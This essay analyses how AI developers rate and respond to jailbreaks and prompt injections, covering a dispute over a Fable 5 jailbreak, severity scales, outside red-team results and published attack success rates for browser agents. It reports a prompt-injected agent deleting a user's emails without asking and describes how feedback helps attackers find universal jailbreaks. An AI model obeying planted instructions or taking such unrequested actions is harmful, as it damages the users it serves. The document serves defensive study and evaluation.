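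If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The results are weaker evidence about what else the method could do. If it would unlock something dangerous in one in every 20 code collections, researchers who tried it on five would have a 77% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account includes no results from testing the method on harder targets.

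Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also became less mild. Its statement on 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities, while its post on 30 June also mentioned the exploit demonstration. Writing exploits belongs to the high-risk class, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The jailbreak therefore produced at least one behaviour that the classifiers were apparently meant to stop, even if the result was of no use to an attacker. Anthropic called it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. The company was judging an incident in its own product while that product was off the market, and it published the detailed classes only after the dispute was over.

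Much less is public about the government's reasoning, and most of what is known comes from Anthropic, the company the government acted against. Anthropic says the order cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

There are still serious arguments for acting. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies severe risks from AI, argues in its newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose foreseeable national security risks large enough to prompt intervention if another technology posed them. Fable's safeguards were the main thing keeping Mythos-level cyber abilities from the public. Officials could not have known at first how far the new method extended. They could restore access later, but they couldn't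 undo a serious attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that testers have found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models, but warns that more limited ones aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous. Under Anthropic's own categories, a narrow jailbreak can also be harmful.

The Center for AI Safety's argument depends on how easily people can break the safeguards, and most independent evidence suggests that Fable is harder to break than other models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the fix. Anthropic reports, in its own words, that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, some government experts thought well of the safeguards that had worried other officials.

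In July, a test published by the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of developing a universal jailbreak for each of four models. $58 was enough for xAI's Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that developing one, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. However, sustained automated attacks in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) obtained 620 answers from Fable 5 that at least four of five judges considered harmful.

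None of these tests settles whether the Amazon method could have unlocked something worse. A short suspension to find out would have been reasonable, particularly if officials had told Anthropic what to test. On the public evidence, 18 days of controls are harder to justify, because a comparison with weaker models should not take that long.

Anthropic also warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would have that effect, since Anthropic suspects no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks. A narrower rule against jailbreaks that give attackers significant new abilities might not, but companies and officials would need to measure those abilities in the same way to apply it.

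### A fix that blocks over 99% of attempts

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocked requests against the added protection.

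The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Attackers can change a technique once it stops working, and variants may succeed more often, as the Core Rule Set team found with its bug bounty fixes.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who only wanted what the Amazon researchers obtained might therefore get it from Opus 4.8 or from a competitor's model.

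Under the cost rule from the code library, a classifier should never block a request if missing it would do no harm. By that rule, the fix alone makes little sense if Anthropic's account of the harm is right. It makes more sense if the same classifier also stops related requests that would be harmful, or if officials wanted the bypass fixed before they would lift the controls.

Passing the request to Opus 4.8 at least makes a false alarm less disruptive. Suppose a refusal costs a programmer $1 in lost time, a weaker model's answer costs $0.10, and a miss costs $10,000. Under the same rule, the threshold for blocking falls from about 0.01% to 0.001%, so the classifier can reasonably block requests that are even more likely to be harmless. This fallback may be much of the reason Anthropic can use such a wide margin.

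In September, Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, which lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Within three months of the order, the company was allowing most of what the jailbreak had unlocked. This fits its view that the behaviour was low-risk, though other models had also improved by then. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has greater cyber abilities. The new safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of another recent model, Opus 5.

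### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have had a common severity score for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Trojan Source, for example, scored 8.3. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system, because a security problem that nobody will fully solve requires a standard way to set priorities.

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners and published it in early July. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

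- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

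The first two axes describe how much harm a jailbreak could do, like the damage from a miss in the code library. The other two affect how many attackers use it, which is q in the library's formula. Anthropic treats skill in cybersecurity and skill with AI models separately. A jailbreak that is very useful to an expert hacker but requires rare skill in prompting would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

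The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Expected harm depends on the damage from an attack multiplied by the number of attacks. If each extra point stands for a fixed multiple, adding points has the same effect as multiplying these quantities. For example, if every point means three times the harm or three times the use, a jailbreak with a total of 8 is nine times as serious as one with a total of 6.

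The shortcut fails when a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability. Such a jailbreak causes no extra harm, however many people use it, but it could still score points on the other three axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives one of the company's examples at this level, a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

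Assessors may raise the computed level if they think the points understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak can't be fixed in the near term or is worse in combination with another one. They may not lower it, so a company can't compute a high level for its own product and then argue for a lower one. The company can still give low scores in the first place, and the decision with the largest effect is whether to score capability gain as zero or slightly higher.

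According to Anthropic, the jailbreak in the Amazon report provided no capability gain, so it would rate CJS-0. This means Anthropic proposed a scale on which its own incident would barely count. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, helped draft the scale, which is some reassurance that the rule isn't merely an excuse. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer AI models and would benefit from the same rule.

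### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes an AI model find it at different times.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so its capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, which could make the total misleadingly low for a flaw in so many systems. The assessor could then raise the level, because Anthropic allows this for reasons that include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software.

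Today, Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. The same jailbreak produces the same answer, but the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0 even if the technique is public or a beginner could use it.

A severity level on this scale therefore applies only to a particular date, and it can fall before people are safe. Once scanners can find a flaw, a jailbreak that finds it gives attackers nothing new, even if thousands of companies haven't installed the patch. Those companies still need to install it quickly, but repairing the AI model's safeguards won't help them.

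Even so, if assessors know what other tools can do, they can use a scale based on capability gain to separate the urgent cases from the rest. Picklescan's CVSS scores could not be used this way because they were nearly identical.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says that without a common method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend limited resources on lower-risk issues first. Amazon and Google DeepMind say they contributed to the framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft, as the table shows. The scores and the role of capability gain in the Forum's column come from Tom's Hardware's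 *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How readily attackers can use it | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Capability gain score | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3, like the other three axes |
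| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Special role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores |

The Forum gives a jailbreak 0 for capability scope if it works for only one action or target and attackers can't adapt it, and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign. For ease of deployment, a jailbreak scores 0 if an expert has to guide the model, and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. For ease of discovery, it scores 0 if finding it takes great expense, special access or specialised equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

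Capability gain is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware, a 0 means that the jailbreak offers no improvement on existing models or tools, and a 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable as one with no safeguards. Because these descriptions use different baselines, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model could fit both if other tools could already do everything that model can. Since capability gain limits the final rating, assessors would need to agree on which description takes precedence.

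The Forum expects companies to deal with even a jailbreak rated 0 through their usual policies and security practices. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have rated the Amazon jailbreak 0 and still fixed it without treating it as an emergency.

The framework is not ready to settle disputes. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. It still plans to test whether different assessors give similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. The first test matters most for a case like Fable's, in which the company and the government saw the same jailbreak and apparently reached very different conclusions.

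### Problems with comparing against other tools

Both scales depend on a baseline that changes as AI models improve, so jailbreaks that once gave attackers a large advantage will later give them none. A changing baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first, because blocking something an attacker can easily get elsewhere does little to hinder him.

But every company can make the same argument. Suppose five companies' models will all help with a certain attack. If one company fixes its model, attackers can switch to another, so each company can truthfully rate its own jailbreak at zero. If all five fixed their models, attackers could no longer get this help from any of them. A scale that rates each jailbreak separately doesn't measure this shared benefit, so it gives no company a reason to fix its model first.

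If assessors count whatever a cheaply jailbroken model can do as widely available, one company's weak safeguards make every other company's jailbreaks look less severe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attack that drew harmful cyber information from Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to develop. Anthropic's evidence in the Fable case was better than evidence from jailbroken models, because Anthropic reported that the other models produced the results without any jailbreak.

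The classifiers and the severity scales also use different criteria. Fable's classifiers are meant to block all help with denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Tom's Hardware uses the same kind of attack as an example of low capability gain, since criminals already sell it as a service. A jailbreak could therefore break one of Anthropic's strictest rules and still be rated zero. These criteria are compatible, because a company may refuse to help with a crime even if the criminal has other options. But a low severity rating doesn't prove that the classifier is working as intended.

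### Neither scale has a level that stops a release

Anthropic intends to use its severity scale to decide how fast to respond to new jailbreaks. The most severe class includes jailbreaks that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. For this class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Kumari's *Explained* describes how the Forum's framework helps companies prioritise repairs. Anthropic hopes that a shared standard will also help companies launch models safely and help governments decide when to act. But Anthropic doesn't name a severity level at which a company should delay a launch or withdraw a model.

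Companies usually base those decisions on what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers capability thresholds, the levels of cyber ability at which a developer should take extra precautions, and adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders. Developers can use a threshold to decide that a model needs strong safeguards, but not to judge how serious a known hole in those safeguards may be at release.

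A company could fill this gap by refusing to release a model with any known jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher. The discoverability score should reflect how easy the jailbreak will be to find in the weeks after release, when thousands of people can look for it. Before release, perhaps only a few testers know about it and all of them keep it secret, so a score based on that period would be 0 and would understate the risk.

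Capability gain usually moves in the other direction, falling as competitors catch up. A jailbreak gives attackers the most when the company's model is the most capable one available. Waiting a few months can therefore lower the severity of a bypass even if nobody fixes it. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix their software, but they can't use the new model to find the flaws during that time.

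Withdrawing a model should require a higher severity level than delaying one, because by then people have started to depend on it. If Anthropic had learned of the Amazon jailbreak on 8 June, it could have postponed the launch with little harm to customers beyond the wait. Instead, four days later, it had to cut off everyone using Fable, including defenders.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. This should bring up more disputes early, when a delay causes little disruption. But it won't catch every jailbreak. The US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours.

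## OpenAI's releases: bypasses found by outside testers

OpenAI also lets outsiders attack its models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported and released the model in July 2026, although AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been taken off the market because of a narrower jailbreak.

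Most public information about these tests comes from OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe their abilities, tests and safeguards, so readers usually get the outside testers' findings in OpenAI's words.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe harm, to decide what safeguards a model needs. The framework's two relevant levels are High and Critical. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

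According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development and internal use. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

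At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its public accounts, OpenAI doesn't quantify this standard or require a model to be free of jailbreaks. It says in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Staff first write an internal Safeguards Report, which includes details that OpenAI withholds from the public because they could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation based on the report. The leadership has much the same role as the authorizing official in a US federal agency, except that most victims of a misused model would be outside the company. AISI and other outside testers supply evidence, but there is no mention in the cards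 of a right to block a release.

### Why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks

OpenAI was less concerned about jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that work on only one task. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required rises exponentially if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one.

Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one blocked step ends the attempt, only about one attempt in 200 succeeds. With a universal jailbreak that gets each step through 99.9% of the time, 95% of attempts succeed.

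The argument is weaker if the attacker can retry a blocked step. Completing all 50 steps then takes about 56 tries, only about six more than if nothing were blocked. Protection against narrow jailbreaks therefore depends on OpenAI noticing repeated blocks and acting on them. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, but an attacker may have several accounts.

For Astra, OpenAI still gives priority to reusable attacks, but it also tracks failures on a single task if they would allow an important step towards severe harm. It adds that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation.

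### Three releases in 2026

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model from April 2026, in six hours and could not verify the final fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's protections as the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". These accounts can both be right, because OpenAI was comparing the safeguards with its own earlier ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that such a comparison can show that a model has improved but not that it is secure.

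OpenAI also launched a bug bounty that let selected researchers submit universal jailbreaks (thezvi, *GPT 5.5*). The public may never learn what they found, because participants in OpenAI's bounty programme must sign a confidentiality agreement covering all their prompts and findings, according to AI Frontiers.

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the safeguards. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI considers jailbreaks of this kind the most important to block.

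Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have found weaker ones. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid to qualify, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved.

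| Release and tester | Universal jailbreak found | Effort | OpenAI's response | Did the testers confirm the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Yes | Six hours | Changed the safeguards | No, AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Yes, in every round | Often hours | Worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by launch | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | Not disclosed | More than a month of testing | Mitigated all findings before launch | Not disclosed |
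| Astra, four private organisations | None that met the criteria | Not disclosed | No qualifying jailbreak to fix | Does not apply |
| Astra, AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The last row is blank because OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra doesn't mention AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 most thoroughly. Without AISI's results or the number of hours the private organisations spent, the improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra is hard to judge from outside tests.

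AISI's times also don't measure how long a criminal would need. OpenAI gave AISI information that ordinary users don't get: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on each classifier's decisions. But far more people have access to a released model, and some of them can spend months looking for a bypass.

### Whether a fix closes one attack or a class

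OpenAI reports a before-and-after result for one jailbreak of GPT-5.6. It used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks. The search took the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks.

With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added more mitigations.

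OpenAI claims that last result only for "this attack". AISI's rounds are better evidence about similar attacks, and they suggest that OpenAI had not blocked the whole class of attacks. If each round of improvements had blocked it, AISI should have needed much longer to find the next jailbreak, or failed to find one. The Core Rule Set team had the same problem with its bug bounty fixes.

OpenAI went further in testing Astra. It reran its collection of known jailbreaks and found that the previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. It also systematically varied established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit. Retests like this can show that a fix covers a class of attacks. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing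 exploits. It added mitigations for those and was still testing them against adapted attacks.

Some of Astra's improvement comes from the model itself. In a test without the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had generated the prompts to beat its earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which suggests that Astra can also refuse kinds of attacks it wasn't trained on.

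Broader fixes also tend to cause more false alarms. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of biology requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Adam Gleave and his co-authors disagree in AI Frontiers, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a developer who blocks only the reported prompt has chosen a narrower fix than necessary. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act.

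### FAR.AI's minimal standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which gives buyers and governments a way to compare safeguards across companies. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI calls the standard minimal because developers can meet it with publicly described defences that some of their competitors already use.

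In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models against the standard. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried the same 1,500 attacks on each model.

The researchers screened the attacks in three stages to save money. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in a subject, then on at least 12 of 24 others. The researchers then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that subject and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

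| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did could probably find more.

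The expert had also tested an earlier version of Grok. The attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The developer had apparently blocked these attacks in biology without protecting the other subjects in the same way.

The figures for the two stronger models are lower bounds. If all 1,000 random attacks fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker choosing at random would need more than 300 tries on average. This bound applies only to attacks built at random from the same components.

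The researchers used AI judges to decide whether each answer was harmful, and checked their decisions against human judgments on 600 examples. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In the cyber examples, they missed 11.4% of real successes. If those misses were evenly spread, a cyber jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 71% and would not count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a result of zero doesn't rule out jailbreaks just above the threshold for universal.

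### How Sol could pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them in every round, probably mainly because their search methods differed. Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and deliberately excluded methods that adjust each attempt based on the model's earlier responses. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks to one target, using detailed feedback from its safeguards.

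Feedback can greatly shorten an attacker's search. A lock with eight dials of ten digits has 100 million combinations, about as many as FAR.AI's components allow. Someone who tries 1,500 combinations at random has a 0.0015% chance of opening it. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, 80 tries are always enough. Real safeguards are less orderly than a lock, but knowing which classifier blocked an attempt, and why, helps an attacker in a similar way.

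The two tests also differed in timing, with AISI's reported rounds taking place before the launch on 9 July and FAR.AI's results dating from the week of 13 July. By then, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. This could account for some of the difference in results, but probably not all of it, because FAR.AI's attacks also produced no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, for which AISI had developed one in only six hours.

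The two results are compatible. FAR.AI's test is good at identifying models that anyone can break with little effort using public methods, and Sol is not one of them. The test can't distinguish a model that resists skilled attackers for a day from one that resists them for a year. Developers deciding whether to release a model like Sol should give more weight to AISI's result, because the people most able to cause severe harm are also likely to adapt their attacks.

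### The cost of finding a bypass as a release threshold

Both tests measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, in dollars or hours. A developer could choose to release a model only if finding a universal jailbreak takes more than a set amount of money or time.

Refusing to release any model with a known universal jailbreak would discourage developers from looking for one. A company that invited AISI to test its model over several rounds would have to delay release, while a company that tested for an afternoon and found nothing could ship. The rule would also hide progress. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although testers still broke every system. A threshold based on the effort needed to find a jailbreak would recognise that improvement.

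However, the cost depends heavily on who is searching. FAR.AI's random search puts the cost for Sol above $14,000. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour and a jailbreak takes ten hours, AISI's approach would cost $2,000, though a real attacker would lack AISI's inside view. Sol would therefore pass a $10,000 threshold under the first estimate and fail it under the second. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

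Attackers can also share the cost of finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 people split the cost of one that took $14,000 to find, each pays $14. A developer can counter this by finding and blocking jailbreaks quickly. A $14,000 jailbreak that lasts 100 days costs $140 per day of use, while one that OpenAI blocks after two days costs $7,000 per day. OpenAI has a rapid response team for this purpose and says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. It has not published how long a fix usually takes, which would be as useful to outsiders as the cost of the search. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may also use it for a long time before anyone notices.

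The minimum acceptable cost of a jailbreak should rise with the model's capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had access and someone had directed it to attack. A jailbreak of Sol is therefore more dangerous than one of GPT-5.5, but much less dangerous than one of Astra, which can break into well-protected systems. A jailbreak that costs a few thousand dollars might be tolerable in Sol but unacceptable in Astra.

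OpenAI limited Astra's release partly for this reason. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, and everyone else got a version with strict safeguards. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. These compensating controls reduce the number of people who can benefit from a jailbreak, but they don't help if an attacker takes over a trusted account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

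A workable threshold would specify the testing in advance. For example, OpenAI could require two outside experts with AISI's level of access to spend 80 hours testing the final safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities. The 80 hours would restart after each significant fix. GPT-5.6 would probably have failed this test, since AISI often needed only hours to find a jailbreak.

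The release may still have been justified. OpenAI argues that broad access to the model helps defenders more than attackers, because the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. A long delay would have withheld that help, and criminals could have turned to systems with weaker safeguards in the meantime. Launching without an outside retest of the final safeguards is harder to justify. If AISI could find a new jailbreak within hours, checking the last round of fixes would have added little to the schedule, and OpenAI's leadership would have known whether it was accepting the risk of a rare bypass or of one that an expert could find in a day.

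## Anthropic's browser and coding agents: release with a published miss rate

OpenAI doesn't say publicly how often its safeguards may fail before it would hold back a model. Anthropic doesn't state such a limit for its AI agents either, which are models that take actions for users, such as filling in forms or running commands. But it has published how often attacks on these agents succeeded in tests, so outsiders can check its release decisions against the figures. The agents include Claude for Chrome, which works in a web browser, and Claude Code, which writes and runs software.

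Both agents face prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, email or document. If the agent follows them, it does something its user never asked for. In Anthropic's example, an agent drafting replies to a user's emails reads a hidden instruction to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so a company can't stop prompt injections by banning the accounts in which they appear.

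### Claude for Chrome starts with 1,000 users

Anthropic announced a pilot of Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, in August 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without new protections, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the protections, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

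Anthropic released the product as a pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan while more than one attack in ten still worked. It said it had to fix the remaining vulnerabilities before it could make the product generally available.

Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked the agent from some categories of websites, including financial services, and advised users to keep it away from legal and medical sites. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read AI blog, gave Anthropic credit for spending most of its announcement on the risks.

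A limit on users can do the work of a very large repair. The expected number of successful attacks is:

Users × attacks each user's agent meets × success rate

If each user's agent encounters one attack a month, an attack success rate of 11.2% means 112 successful attacks a month among 1,000 users and 112,000 among a million. To reduce the larger number to 112 through fixes alone, Anthropic would have to cut the success rate to about one in 9,000.

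A small pilot probably lowers the second term as well, because attackers have little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people. Blocking financial sites reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. But limiting the pilot's size doesn't make the agent safer for the participants, each of whom faces the same 11.2%. They at least volunteered after reading about the risk, unlike the people whose messages were in their inboxes.

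### Wider access and a harder test

The limit only buys time, since the protection it gives disappears as the company admits more users. Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date | Who could use it | Attack success rate published with the release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers as well | No new figure |
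| 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The rates come from three different tests, so comparing them overstates or understates the progress. For November, Anthropic ran the old and new protections against the same automated attacker, which adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Sonnet 4, 10.7% of attacks got past the original protections and 2.0% got past the new ones. This is roughly a fivefold improvement, so if attacks per user stayed constant, the total number of successful attacks would rise once there were more than about 5,000 users.

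The lowest rate in November was 1.4%, for Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. It then accepted that risk and released the agent to every Max subscriber.

By 2026, the newest models had a 0% failure rate on a version of the older test, even without the extra classifiers. Anthropic therefore retired the test and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best protections of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had also changed its grading and some model settings, but the stronger attacks probably account for most of the increase from 1.4%.

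Subscribers who read the November figure as their own risk from an attack therefore underestimated skilled attackers, who could succeed about twelve times as often. Developers of any classifier can face this problem. If they keep an old test, its rate drifts towards zero as they train against similar attacks. If they replace it, the rate jumps even though the product hasn't changed. Anthropic published the old version's score on the new test, which at least lets readers see how much the first figure depended on the attacks used.

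With current protections, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, judged them all low in severity, and released the product while still working on them. The general release also let the agent act without asking for approval each time, while a classifier checked its actions. Anthropic had first tried this feature in Claude Code.

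### Claude Code stops asking by default

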